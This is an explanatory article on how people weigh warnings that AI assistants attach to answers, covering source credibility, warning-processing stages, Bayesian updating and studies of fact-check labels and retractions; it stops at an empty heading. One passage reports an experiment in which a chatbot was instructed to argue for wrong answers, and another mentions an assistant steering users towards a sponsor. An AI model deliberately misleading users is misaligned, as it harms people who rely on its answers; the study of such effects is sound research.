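# Warnings from a trusted AI assistant: source credibility, discounting and spoken delivery

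## What it means to discount a warning, and why the source matters

AI assistants such as ChatGPT often attach warnings to their own answers. Suppose someone has used one every day for a year and has rarely caught it in a mistake. She asks how much of a painkiller she can take in a day. The assistant gives a figure without hedging, then adds, "I may be wrong about this; check with a pharmacist." Her trust in the assistant could lead her to act on the figure, because it is probably right, or to ring the pharmacist first, because the warning is probably right too.

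*Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental-health advice that 41 language models give, found a recommendation to consult a professional in 85% of 35,055 answers, and in 95% of those where the question came from a patient or caregiver. Only 11% of answers said that the model was not qualified to give medical advice, rising to 21% when the question was about medication. The rate varied widely between models, and Qwen 3.5 Plus included such a statement in 91% of its answers.

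To discount a warning is to change one's belief or behaviour less than the information in the warning justifies. Some warnings carry almost no information about the answer they accompany, so ignoring a warning is not always discounting it. The next section uses probability to work out how much change a warning justifies. Persuasion researchers use the word differently. Their "discounting cue" is any information that gives an audience reason to distrust a message. The line about the pharmacist is a discounting cue for the dose, and the user discounts the warning if she gives that cue too little weight.

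### Source credibility

Source credibility is how expert and how trustworthy an audience takes a source to be. Expertise is whether the source is in a position to know, for example whether an assistant has the pharmacology right, and trustworthiness is whether it honestly passes on what it knows. An assistant could be well informed and still steer people towards a sponsor's product, or it could be candid but wrong.

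People do not seem to be good at telling honest error from deliberate misleading. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had psychology undergraduates discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot, and showed them the correct answer after each conversation. The researchers instructed one group's chatbot to argue for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. Students in this group noticed that the chatbot was often wrong, but when asked why, they rated honest error and deliberate misleading as about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9).

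A warning affects both components of credibility, possibly in opposite directions. "I may be wrong about this" admits limited expertise, but it is also something an honest adviser would say. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that users take such a line as a sign of honesty or self-awareness and miss the caution in it. If they do, the warning could make the assistant seem more credible than before.

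*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) provides the classic evidence that the source matters. The researchers gave Yale students booklets of short articles on current issues and varied only the name at the end of each. One article, on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, carried the name of either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Across four topics, the net share of cases in which students moved towards the article's position was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. The two groups did about equally well on a quiz about the facts in the articles (84.0% and 81.5% correct). The name therefore affected whether students accepted an article's position but had little effect on how much they learned, and Hovland and Weiss summed up the reaction to a distrusted source as "I know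 what he is saying, but I don't believe it".

The experiment had no neutral source, so the gap could come from trusted names helping, distrusted names hurting, or both. That matters for the dose case, where nobody distrusts the assistant and the open question is what effect extra trust has. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of such studies, found that credible sources generally persuade more, but that credibility can make a message less persuasive under some conditions.

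Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, pooled 54 data sets and found that a source's credibility had the most influence when people had no prior attitude on the topic and could not form one from the message itself. The studies used persuasive messages about products and policies, which differ from a factual answer about a drug. Still, someone who asks an assistant for a dose is in a similar position, because she does not know the answer and cannot judge it from the number alone.

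### Author and labeller

In the dose example, the author produces the content, here the figure, and the labeller issues the warning. One party can hold both roles, or two parties can split them. Three arrangements recur below.

A company may show a generic message with every answer, such as "AI can make mistakes". The assistant writes the answer and the company labels it, although a user may well not separate the two. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor (2008) distinguishes warnings, which alert people to act now to avoid a hazard, from notices, which describe a thing's general characteristics and leave the judgement to the reader. By her definitions, "AI can make mistakes" is closer to a notice.

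The assistant may also add an answer-specific warning to its own answer because there is reason to doubt that answer in particular. It is then both author and labeller. Biswas and Lin (2026) point out in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* that this overlap can go further in conversation, where the same assistant may make a claim, name the authority behind it and describe the evidence for it. A web search would at least have shown the user separate documents.

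Finally, an assistant can warn about content it didn't write, such as a news story, a forum post or another chatbot's reply. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a separate AI that reads a conversation and flags risky turns by either the user or the assistant. Under its instructions, an assistant's medical guidance is a candidate for flagging when it lays out a course of action that could affect someone's wellbeing, so a recommended dose could well qualify.

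When an assistant warns about a stranger's post, a user's trust in the assistant makes the warning more credible but not the post. If the assistant is warning about its own answer, that trust makes both the warning and the answer more credible. A result from experiments on other people's content therefore may not apply to the dose case, even if the warning is worded identically.

An assistant's record of giving correct answers can differ from its record of giving warranted warnings. Suppose it has attached "check with a pharmacist" to fifty answers and all fifty turned out to be correct. Those answers are evidence that its facts are reliable, but each warning counts as a false alarm, and Cranor notes that people who have seen false alarms from an indicator are less inclined to take it seriously. The user would then reasonably trust the assistant's facts more than its warnings.

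Generic notices and answer-specific warnings are also harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. *Curbside Chatbots* reports that 95% of answers to patients and caregivers recommended a professional. When the recommendation is that common, it still looks specific to the answer at hand, but it gives the reader almost no information about whether this answer is worse than the last one. The woman with the painkiller cannot tell from one line of text which kind of warning she is reading.

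### The stages a warning has to pass

Research on product labels and safety signs can help identify where trust affects people's response to a warning. The Communication-Human Information Processing (C-HIP) model follows a warning from a source, through a channel such as a printed label, to a receiver. Mayhorn and Wogalter (2010), in *Preface to the Special Issue*, list the stages within the receiver: switching attention to the warning, keeping it there, comprehension and memory, beliefs and attitudes, motivation, and possibly behaviour. A block at any point can stop the process. Four stages are enough here: the user has to notice the warning, understand it, believe it and act on it.

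Noticing comes first, and here trust probably hurts. Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002), in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, report that the more familiar people are with a product, the less likely they are to notice its warnings, to see it as hazardous or to comply. Familiarity is not the same as trust, but a daily user of an assistant tends to have both. She may stop reading once she has the number. (Repetition of the same warning has its own dulling effect, habituation, which a later section takes up.)

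Understanding depends mostly on the wording. Wogalter and colleagues name four parts of an effective warning: a signal word such as "caution", the hazard, the consequences, and instructions for avoiding the hazard. The pharmacist line has the instructions but omits the signal word and what too high a dose would do. It also leaves the hazard vague, since the error could be about the daily maximum or about whether she should take the drug at all. The Hovland and Weiss quiz suggests that a source's credibility has little effect on whether people take in the content, but it can still affect what they think the warning is for. A user may understand every word of the line and still mistake it for good manners or legal cover.

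C-HIP places source credibility among the receiver's attitudes and beliefs. Wogalter and colleagues cite experiments in which the source named on a warning changed how hazardous people rated the product and how believable they found the warning. This effect on belief is the best-supported way a trusted assistant's warning could carry more weight than a stranger's. In the dose case, however, the same source has also given the user a believable number.

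The user then has to act on the warning. In adapting C-HIP to computer security, Cranor notes that people who understand a warning may still not comply because they doubt that the recommended step would help, doubt that they could carry it out, or think it would take too long. Cranor also added capability as a separate component, because some warnings demand things people cannot do. For example, a user told to call the pharmacy at eleven at night may find it closed. Trust in the answer also affects whether she acts, since she has less to gain from calling if she is already fairly sure of the figure.

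Trust can make users more likely to believe a warning they notice but less likely to notice it, and these effects can cancel out. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of occasional users notice a warning and 60% of those believe it, so 48% of occasional users believe it. If only 50% of devoted users notice the warning but 90% of those believe it because they trust the assistant more, the share is 45%. An experiment that made everyone read the warning would show that trust greatly increases belief, while a study of normal use would show that trust slightly reduces it. Hovland and Weiss ran the first kind of study, and they said their results apply to a "captive audience".

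Cranor cautions that people skip some stages and repeat others, and she offers her framework as a checklist for finding failures, not as a precise model of the mind.

### What studies measure

Studies of warnings differ in which result they record, and five outcomes cover most of them.

| Outcome | Meaning | In the dose case |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | How likely a person thinks the content is to be true | How sure she is of the figure |
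| Stated trust | How a person rates the source when asked | Her score for the assistant on a questionnaire |
| Reliance | Acting on the answer | She takes that dose |
| Checking | Seeking confirmation or evidence | She rings the pharmacist |
| Sharing | Passing the content on | She texts the figure to her sister |

One of these can change without the others changing. The simplest reason is that belief comes in degrees and most actions do not. If the warning takes her from 95% to 85% sure, but she would take the dose at anything above 80%, a study that measures belief will find an effect while one that measures reliance will not.

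*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of studies of people making decisions with AI advice, describes trust as a broad attitude to a system and reliance as behaviour, case by case. This distinction suggests another reason why stated trust and reliance can differ: someone can rely on a system she does not much trust because she has no alternative. Jones and colleagues saw something like this in their second experiment, where students never learned the correct answers. Students whose chatbot had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row rated it as incorrect more often than those with the accurate chatbot did (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). On the fifth question, they adopted its answer 89% of the time, against 90% for the accurate chatbot. They knew little about that question, with an average confidence of 23% beforehand, so even if they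 doubted the chatbot, they may have had no better basis for an answer.

The instructions in that experiment also told every student that "The advisor may not always be correct" and asked them to think critically. This is more or less a generic notice from the researchers. The experiment had no group without the notice, so its effect is unknown, but it did not stop people from following a bad adviser.

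Checking is hard to observe. Biswas and Lin sorted users' replies in a large collection of real conversations into accepting, checking and challenging. They found that replies after an answer with uncertain wording leaned only slightly towards checking over accepting (a ratio of 1.10). But their records contain only what users typed to the assistant. If the woman rings the pharmacist and then comes back with her next question, she counts as accepting the answer, and if she never writes back, she is not in the data.

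Wogalter and colleagues explain that studies of actual compliance are costly and can put participants at risk, so many researchers ask people what they would do instead. Some work on AI also relies on stated intention. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, describes a three-item trust questionnaire that predicts people's intention to rely on a system, but cautions that a trust score alone cannot establish good judgement.

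The measured effect of credibility also depends on when it is measured. In the Hovland and Weiss study, the advantage of trusted sources had nearly disappeared after four weeks, because agreement with them had fallen and agreement with distrusted sources had risen. Kumkale and colleagues likewise found that credibility's influence faded quickly in the conditions where it had been strongest. A warning's effect on belief a minute later may therefore be a poor predictor of what the user does with the same figure next month.

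Even a direct measure of reliance doesn't show whether a warning helped. People over-rely when they follow a wrong answer and under-rely when they reject a correct one. Raees and Papangelis use "appropriate reliance" only for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A warning that made everyone reject every answer would eliminate overreliance but be useless, so researchers must record whether each answer was correct before they can count a fall in reliance as a success.

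## What a warning should do to belief when the source is trusted

A warning is evidence against an answer only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with correct ones. How much it should lower a person's confidence depends on the size of that difference and on how confident she was beforehand. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence, combines the two. Trust in an assistant can affect both, because a trusting user may start out surer of the answer and may also take the warning more seriously.

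### Bayes' rule for a single warning

Suppose the woman with the painkiller is 90% sure of any figure her assistant gives, and 900 of every 1,000 such answers are in fact correct. Suppose also that the assistant attaches a warning to 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its correct ones. (These figures, like those in the worked examples below, are illustrative.) Of every 1,000 answers, 60 wrong ones and 90 correct ones will then have a warning. Since 90 of those 150 are correct, a warning should lower her confidence from 90% to 60%.

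Odds make the calculation shorter. A 90% chance of being correct is the same as odds of 9 to 1, because nine answers are correct for every one that is wrong. The warning's likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 10%, or 6. If she looks only at answers with a warning, she keeps six times as large a share of the wrong ones as of the correct ones, so the odds in favour of the answer shrink by a factor of six:

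odds after the warning = odds before the warning ÷ likelihood ratio

Nine divided by six is 1.5, and odds of 1.5 to 1 are a 60% chance. (Textbooks usually multiply, because they define the ratio the other way up.) The same rule gives these results for other users and other warnings:

| Confidence before | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 60% | 30 |
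| 90% | 2 | 82% | 8 |
| 90% | 1 | 90% | 0 |
| 60% | 6 | 20% | 40 |
| 99% | 6 | 94% | 5 |

A generic notice such as "AI can make mistakes" has a likelihood ratio of 1, since it appears under every answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, explain that evidence with a ratio of 1 should have no impact on belief, so a daily user who ignores the notice isn't making a mistake. A newcomer who thought the assistant never erred could still learn from the notice, but she only needs to learn this once.

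The absence of a warning is informative too. In the example, 810 of the 850 answers without a warning are correct, so a user should be about 95% confident in such an answer.

### When a smaller drop is discounting

In the table, the doubtful user's belief starts at 60% and falls 40 points, while the trusting user's falls 30. Both saw the same warning and gave it exactly the weight it deserves, so the trusting user did not discount it, despite the smaller drop. Hahn and colleagues note that a given ratio moves belief more in the middle of the scale than at the extremes. With a ratio of 6, the drop is largest (about 42 points) for someone who starts at 71%.

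A fairer comparison uses the ratio implied by a person's change of belief, which is her odds before the warning divided by her odds after it. Someone who goes from 90% to 80% has moved from odds of 9 to odds of 4, so the implied ratio is 2.25. Someone who goes from 60% to 40% has the same implied ratio, though her drop in percentage points is twice as large. If the warning's actual ratio is 6, both people have discounted it by the same amount.

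Calculating implied ratios requires precise measurement. Hahn and colleagues considered calculating them from their data but judged their 11-point scale too coarse. A coarse scale is most problematic for the most trusting users, because a drop from 99% to 98% cuts the odds by about half.

A study of AI warnings also needs a benchmark for how much belief should change. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, argue that researchers need an optimal model to compare people with before they can measure bias. *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain* similarly criticizes research on biased belief because many of its study designs produce results that are "not obviously inconsistent with Bayesian principles". A study of AI warnings has this weakness if it reports only how many points belief dropped among high-trust and low-trust users.

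A user who discounts a warning may still be reasoning well from what she knows. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) model a person who is told how often a signal appears in each case but does not fully trust those rates. She averages them with her own alternative rates, weighting each set by how much she trusts it. If the company truthfully states the 60% and 10% rates, but the user thinks it equally likely that the warning is boilerplate that appears on half of all answers, right or wrong, her averages are 55% for wrong answers and 30% for correct ones. That is a ratio of about 1.8, so her confidence in the answer falls only to 83%.

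In their model, rare signals change belief less. If the company states rates of 6% and 1%, the ratio is still 6, but the same user's averages become 28% and 25.5%. Her belief now falls only to 89%, because boilerplate explains why she is seeing a warning at all much better than the stated rates do. Noor and Yang compare this to an email in which a work acquaintance asks for money. The request is so improbable that the reader suspects a scam. Rarity should matter less for a daily user, who knows from experience how often the warning appears.

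### Warnings about someone else's content

Now suppose the assistant warns about a stranger's forum post, which the user initially thinks is 60% likely to be true. Her trust in the assistant affects only the ratio, so the more she trusts its warnings, the more her belief in the post falls. It falls to 20% if she trusts the warnings and gives them a ratio of 6, but only to 50% if she distrusts them and gives them a ratio of 1.5.

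*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares philosophers' two leading accounts of where such ratios might come from. In the one by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source is always right, an unreliable one answers as if tossing a coin, and the listener is unsure which kind she has. Suppose she thinks there is a 71% chance (five in seven) that the labeller is reliable. She should expect it to flag a false post with a probability of about 86% (71% plus half of the remaining 29%) and a true post with a probability of 14%, which gives a ratio of 6. A 20% chance that the labeller is reliable gives the ratio of 1.5.

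These ratios are also upper limits. Hahn and colleagues show that a partly reliable source can change beliefs only so far, however strong its evidence, so more emphatic wording would not raise the ratios. They also depend heavily on what an unreliable labeller would do. If the user suspects that it would flag everything, a 71% chance of reliability gives a ratio of 3.5, and belief in the post falls to 30% instead of 20%. An assistant with a reputation for excessive caution has this problem even among people who mostly trust it.

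People seem to combine source and content in roughly this way. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students short dialogues. In one, a speaker argued that a drug was safe because he had read, either in *Science* or in a circular email, that one experiment, or fifty, had found no side effects. The students found the argument more convincing with a better source and with more evidence, and the two together had a stronger effect than their separate effects would suggest. In a second experiment, 120 undergraduates rated an energy drink before and after reading a case for it from a consumer watchdog or a spam email. The source made a significant difference only when the argument was of middling strength. The Bayesian account can accommodate this pattern or the opposite one, depending on where people are on the scale, so this is a lenient test. Both experiments used written arguments in favour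 of a claim, and neither involved a warning.

A surprising warning should also change how much the user trusts the labeller. In an example from *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019), someone tells you that the Earth is flat, and you become very slightly more inclined to believe it but also consider the speaker less reliable. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) found evidence that people do revise their trust in this way.

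In the Bovens and Hartmann model, if a user is 90% sure of a post, a warning about it lowers the chance that the labeller is reliable from 71% to 33%. If she is 60% sure, the chance falls only to 67%. For the user who was 90% sure, the labeller's *next* warning has a ratio of 2 instead of 6. Applying that lower ratio to the present warning would be a mistake, because she would be using her confidence in the post twice, as her starting point and again as grounds for dismissing the warning. She would end up 82% sure of the post when she should be 60% sure. This mistake is true discounting, and it probably feels like common sense to the person making it ("that can't be right, so the checker must be bad").

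Judging a source by whether it agrees with you has limits even when done properly. Merdes and colleagues simulated listeners who received ten reports from one source and revised their trust according to how well each report fitted their current beliefs. These listeners were hardly more accurate than one whose trust never changed. Those who began with mild trust could not discover that a source was consistently wrong, even in the other leading model, by Erik Olsson, which explicitly allows for such sources. Finding out how past claims turned out would help. The woman who has "rarely caught" her assistant in a mistake may have little such evidence, since many wrong answers would have sounded plausible to her.

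### Warnings about the assistant's own answer

When the assistant warns about its own answer, trust can raise both the user's initial belief in the answer and the weight they give the warning. Suppose a trusting user is 90% confident in the answer and gives the warning a likelihood ratio of 6, which lowers their confidence to 60%. A doubtful user who starts at 60% and gives the warning a ratio of 1.5 ends at 50%. The trusting user's confidence falls three times as far, 30 points rather than 10, but they are still more likely to take the dose. Whether trust makes people respond more to a warning is therefore a separate question from whether it makes them safer afterwards.

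A user who has learned from false alarms to trust the assistant's facts but not its warnings might start out 90% confident in a claim. If they treat the warning as 1.5 times as likely when the claim is wrong as when it is right, their confidence falls to 86%.

The standard models do not quite fit this case. Merdes and colleagues point out that both models treat a source's reliability as independent of whether the claim is true. That is reasonable when the assistant is assessing a stranger's post, but whether the assistant's own answer is correct depends directly on how good the assistant is. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) makes the general point that several pieces of evidence from one source are not independent when its reliability is uncertain. So the user should not treat the answer and the warning as independent evidence. A warning about one dose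 is some evidence about the assistant's knowledge of pharmacology in general, and it may reasonably change her confidence in last week's answer about a different drug.

### Why "I am unreliable" is not a paradox

A listener can weigh an assistant's warning that it is unreliable like any other evidence. *Self-Deprecating Testimony* (2006), a philosophy blog post, considers a speaker who says she is unreliable. If she is reliable, the statement is false and the listener shouldn't believe it, and if she is unreliable, it is true and the listener should, but the statement itself doesn't seem to indicate which is the case. The post tentatively suggests ignoring such statements. A reader's comment underneath has a better answer, which is to compare the share of reliable people who would say this with the share of unreliable people who would. The ratio of those shares is the statement's likelihood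 ratio.

An assistant that is right 90% of the time can truthfully say that it is sometimes wrong. It can also be poor at pharmacology and still recognise that weakness well. The warning would be a real paradox only if the source were always wrong, because such a source could not truthfully say so.

A listener can doubt a speaker's competence more easily than the speaker can. *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that there is "definitely nothing logically problematic" about doubting someone else's competence, and that the threat of incoherence arises when people doubt their own. In one of its examples, a speaker says that there is a cat in the distance and that he is severely near-sighted. Something is wrong with his state of mind if he gives no sign that the second remark qualifies the first, but a listener can just become less sure about the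 cat.

Self-criticism can be more credible than criticism of others. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, imagines an island of knights, who are always right, and fools, who answer at random. A visitor thinks each islander is equally likely to be either. If one islander calls another a knight, the visitor should be 75% sure that it is true. If an islander calls himself a knight, the visitor should be only 67% sure, because the only mistake an islander can make about himself is to claim to be a knight when he is a fool. An islander who calls another a fool is 75% likely to be right, but one who calls himself a fool must be one, because no knight would say it.

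Real assistants vary in reliability, and the best of them do say "I may be wrong". How this warning affects a user's confidence depends on which kind of assistant she thinks would give it. Suppose careful assistants are right 95% of the time and careless ones 70%, and she is 80% sure that hers is careful. Her confidence in a given answer is then the weighted average, 90%, which Barnett calls the source's expected reliability. If careless assistants give the warning six times as often as careful ones, hearing it lowers the chance that hers is careful to 40% and her confidence in the answer to 80%. If careful assistants give it six times as often, hearing it raises that chance to 96% and her confidence to 94%. These figures leave out any evidence the warning gives about the particular answer.

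### Four rival predictions

These calculations allow at least four different outcomes when a trusted assistant warns about its own answer.

Trust in the answer may outweigh the warning. If a devoted user starts out 99% sure of the answer and the warning has a ratio of 6, her confidence should fall only to 94%. If she acts on anything above 80%, she still takes the dose. If this is all that happens, trusting users will rely on more of the answers that carry warnings, but their implied ratio will be the same as everyone else's. If the implied ratio falls as people become surer of the answer, they are also discounting the warning, perhaps by counting their confidence twice as described above.

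Trust in the assistant may instead strengthen its warning, as it does when the warning is attached to a stranger's post. If so, the implied ratio should rise with trust. To check that trust in the labeller is responsible, a researcher could keep the answer the same but attribute the warning to someone the user has no reason to trust. The added strength should then disappear.

Users may also take the warning as a sign of honesty and trust the assistant more, an idea that later experiments on AI warnings address. They should then rate the assistant higher and be more confident in its other answers. But informative warnings make unmarked answers more believable anyway, from 90% to 95% in the first example, so greater confidence in those answers is only weak evidence that users see the assistant as more honest. A generic notice is a cleaner test because its ratio is 1. If people who see it under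 every answer trust the assistant more than people who never see it, the reason is probably what they think the notice reveals about the assistant's character.

Finally, users may take the warning for boilerplate and ignore it. Their implied ratio should then be close to 1 whatever their level of trust, and their opinion of the assistant should not change. For someone who starts at 99%, this is hard to distinguish from trust outweighing the warning, because even full use of a ratio of 6 would lower her belief by only 5 points. The difference would be easier to see on questions where people start at around 70%. The researcher should also ask participants afterwards whether they remember the warning, since people who never noticed it would produce the same numbers. If they noticed it but dismissed it as routine, showing it on fewer answers and saying what is doubtful about each should restore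 some of its effect.

An experiment could test all four by giving people assistants with different track records, varying the warning, and recording people's confidence on a fine scale before and after it appears. It would have to report individual results as well as averages. If all users start at 90%, and half fall to 60% while the other half ignore the warning, the average falls to 75%. That implies a ratio of 3, although no individual user has that ratio.

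## Experiments on warnings about other people's content

When a labeller warns about someone else's content, people who trust the labeller more should lower their belief in the content further. Experiments on headlines, retractions and social media posts mostly support this, but they also find that warnings have some effect on people who say they distrust the labeller. All of these experiments used written warnings. Labels on audio are covered later, with other spoken warnings.

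### Fact-checkers and the people who distrust them

Fact-checkers' labels are among the most widely used warnings on social media. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Participants saw both true and false news posts. A randomly chosen group saw warnings on most of the false posts, and the others saw no warnings. The warnings reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%.

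Participants also answered eight questions about their trust in fact-checkers, such as how often they could trust them "to check the news fairly". MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) reports that in a separate study of 1,000 people, this trust score predicted who chose to see warning labels in a later task, so it seems to capture a real preference. Republicans scored lower than Democrats, and the gap was wider among people who knew more about news and did better on tests of analytic thinking.

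The warnings still reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7% among the most distrustful participants. These figures are for people with a trust score of zero, according to Reynolds's *Fact checks work* (2024). Among the least trusting quarter of participants, the warnings reduced belief by around 20%. In MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024), Rand says that he and Martel saw no evidence of labels backfiring, even among the least trusting.

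People who trusted fact-checkers more responded more strongly to the labels, and the average effect on belief was about twice the effect at zero trust. But Martel and Rand could randomly assign only the labels. People who distrust fact-checkers also differ in their politics and may find some false headlines more plausible to begin with, which could account for part of the gap.

The MIT brief lists five possible reasons why warnings from a distrusted labeller still have an effect. People may accept that one headline is false while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general. They may worry about their reputation if they share something that carries a warning. Some Republicans may express distrust because their party's leaders do, without feeling it deeply. Others may respect fact-checkers' skill but object to their choice of which headlines to check. Finally, a warning may prompt people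 to look at the headline again and spot problems for themselves.

Under this last explanation, a warning can work even if the reader doesn't believe the labeller, as long as she has some other way to tell that the content is wrong. The woman asking about a painkiller has none, and rereading the figure won't help her. Distrusted warnings may therefore work less well on a drug dose than on a lurid headline.

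The sharing experiments asked people what they would do. For actual behaviour, Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* cites Meta's reports that at least 53% of European Facebook and Instagram users who are about to share a post decide not to when they see a fact-checker's warning. TikTok's figure for its "unverified content" warning is about 31%. Maldita.es is a fact-checking organisation that takes part in Meta's programme, so it has an interest in the results. A bigger problem is the lack of a comparison group. Some of those users would have changed their minds without a warning, and we cannot tell from these figures how many.

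Warnings may also affect belief in content that carries no warning. If people treat a missing label as a sign of accuracy, they should become surer of everything else they read, which some researchers call the implied truth effect. Maldita.es points to a 2020 experiment in which labels such as "Disputed" left belief in unlabelled headlines unchanged. The opposite concern is that warnings lower belief in true posts too, and a fall in belief in false posts is good news only if that doesn't happen. In survey experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* found that fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation could make people more suspicious of true information as well as false.

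### Bare warnings and explanations

The wording of a correction probably matters at least as much as who issues it. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, pooled 65 attempts to correct misinformation and measured their effect on belief as a correlation, where 0 is no effect and 1 is a perfect relationship. The overall correlation was .35. It was .38 for rebuttals, which answer a false claim, and .16 for forewarnings, which alert people before they meet it. Rebuttals therefore accounted for about 14% of the variation in belief and forewarnings for about 3% (the correlations squared).

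A notice such as "AI can make mistakes" resembles a forewarning, because it appears before the user has asked anything, when there is no particular claim to rebut. The pharmacist line is harder to classify, because it comes after the claim, as a rebuttal does, but gives no reason to think the figure is wrong. Since rebuttals and forewarnings differ in both timing and content, we can't use the difference in their effectiveness to determine how well a late but unexplained warning should work.

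Walter and Murphy also found larger effects for health (.27) than for politics (.15), which is mildly encouraging for medical warnings. Corrections of misinformation that researchers invented for a study had a much larger effect (.48) than corrections of real-world misinformation (.14). People haven't encountered an invented story before, so they have less to unlearn. The same is often true of someone asking an assistant a new question, so in that respect the larger figure may be more relevant.

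An explanation can also make up for a less authoritative labeller. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* compared simple flags from experts or other users with community notes, in which users explain why a post is misleading. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.59 for expert flags, 0.57 for community flags and 0.63 for notes. Adding reasons raised trust more than replacing ordinary users with experts did. These ratings measure trust in the fact-check, though, and people can trust a warning without changing their minds about the post.

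### Whether the labeller is honest or expert

Fact-checkers claim to be both expert and trustworthy, so studies of their labels cannot show which quality matters. Psychologists have tried to separate the two using retractions. In a typical experiment, participants read a news story that includes a claim, such as the cause of an accident, and then a statement withdrawing it. When they later answer questions about the event, they often still rely on the withdrawn claim. Researchers call this the continued influence effect.

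Guillory and Geraci (2013), in *Correcting erroneous inferences in memory*, had participants read that someone had seen a politician take a bribe, and then read a denial. Participants referred to the bribe less when the denial came from a source high in both expertise and trustworthiness. In two further experiments, the researchers varied one quality while holding the other at a middling level, and only trustworthiness made a difference.

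Ecker and Antonio (2021), in *Can you believe it?*, doubted that these experiments had tested expertise properly. The "expert" sources included the politician himself and his campaign manager, and the non-experts included his rival's wife. These sources differed in how close they were to the events, but none had relevant training and all had a motive to lie. Ecker and Antonio therefore wrote six new stories and chose retractors whom a separate group had rated for expertise and trustworthiness. In one story, which blamed a mining company for killing fish in a river, the possible retractors included a biologist from the water department and an employee of the mine.

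They tested 53 Australian undergraduates and scored how far their answers relied on the withdrawn claim, from 0 to 10. Without a retraction, the average was 5.31. With one, the averages were:

| Retractor | Low trustworthiness | High trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Low expertise | 5.04 | 4.37 |
| High expertise | 5.19 | 4.33 |

Only retractions from trustworthy sources reliably reduced reliance on the claim. Expertise again made no difference, although participants did notice it. They saw a slightly larger gap between the high and low sources in expertise (about 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 4) than in trustworthiness (about 0.9). Ecker and Antonio suggest that people who doubt a retraction mostly suspect a cover-up. In an earlier study by Guillory and Geraci, participants who suspected a cover-up relied more on the original claim.

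A second experiment, with 68 students, did not replicate the result. All the retractors were experts, and only their trustworthiness varied. Neither kind of retraction reduced reliance on the claim. Students scored 5.24 after a trustworthy retraction, 5.88 after an untrustworthy one and 4.93 after none. This time they had to rate the credibility of every message as they read it, which Ecker and Antonio speculate made them unusually sceptical. Twenty-three students apparently believed the trustworthy retraction but still relied on the claim. They gave the retraction the highest possible credibility rating, yet averaged 4.83, compared with 3.13 when the story never mentioned the claim.

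The evidence that trustworthiness matters more than expertise is suggestive at best. If it holds for AI, a user's sense that her assistant is honest would make its warnings more persuasive, while her respect for its knowledge would add little. But these stories invite suspicion, since a mine employee has an obvious reason to say the mine is innocent. An assistant warning about a stranger's forum post usually has no such stake, and expertise might well matter more when nobody suspects a cover-up.

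### When the author's credibility varies too

The experiments above varied the retractor and kept the original source the same. An assistant that warns about its own answer is both the original source and the retractor, so it would help to know how the credibility of the two combines. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) varied the credibility of both in *The continued influence effect and situation models*. They gave 435 young adults in the UK a report about a waterworks that had closed because of dead fish. One reporter blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping chemicals, and another later said there was no evidence of this. Each reporter was either a journalist who had got a past story right or a blogger who had got one wrong.

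Forty-five minutes later, participants agreed more with the accusation if the accuser was credible and less if the retractor was. The accuser's credibility accounted for 14% of the variation in agreement and the retractor's for 12%, setting the other effect aside in each case. Neither effect changed the strength of the other. Participants seem to have judged each statement by the credibility of its own source.

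That is roughly what Bayes' rule recommends, so keeping some belief in a retracted claim can be sensible. *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2025) notes that continued influence is rational when the retractor is less credible than the original source.

If the same pattern held when one source made both the claim and the retraction, extra credibility would strengthen both by similar amounts, and the two effects would roughly cancel out. Users of a more trusted assistant would then be about as confident after a warning as users of a less trusted one. This extrapolates from results with two separate reporters, and a source that corrects itself also reveals something about its own character, which the next section discusses.

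When participants learned about credibility also mattered. Half of them learned who each reporter was only after reading his statement and answering questions about it. For them, the reporter's credibility had no effect on later agreement with the accusation, although they learned of it well before the final test. Before they knew anything about the accuser, they accepted his claim about as readily as the other participants accepted the credible journalist's. A regular user of an assistant knows who is speaking from the start, like the participants whose judgements credibility did affect.

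### An AI tool as the labeller

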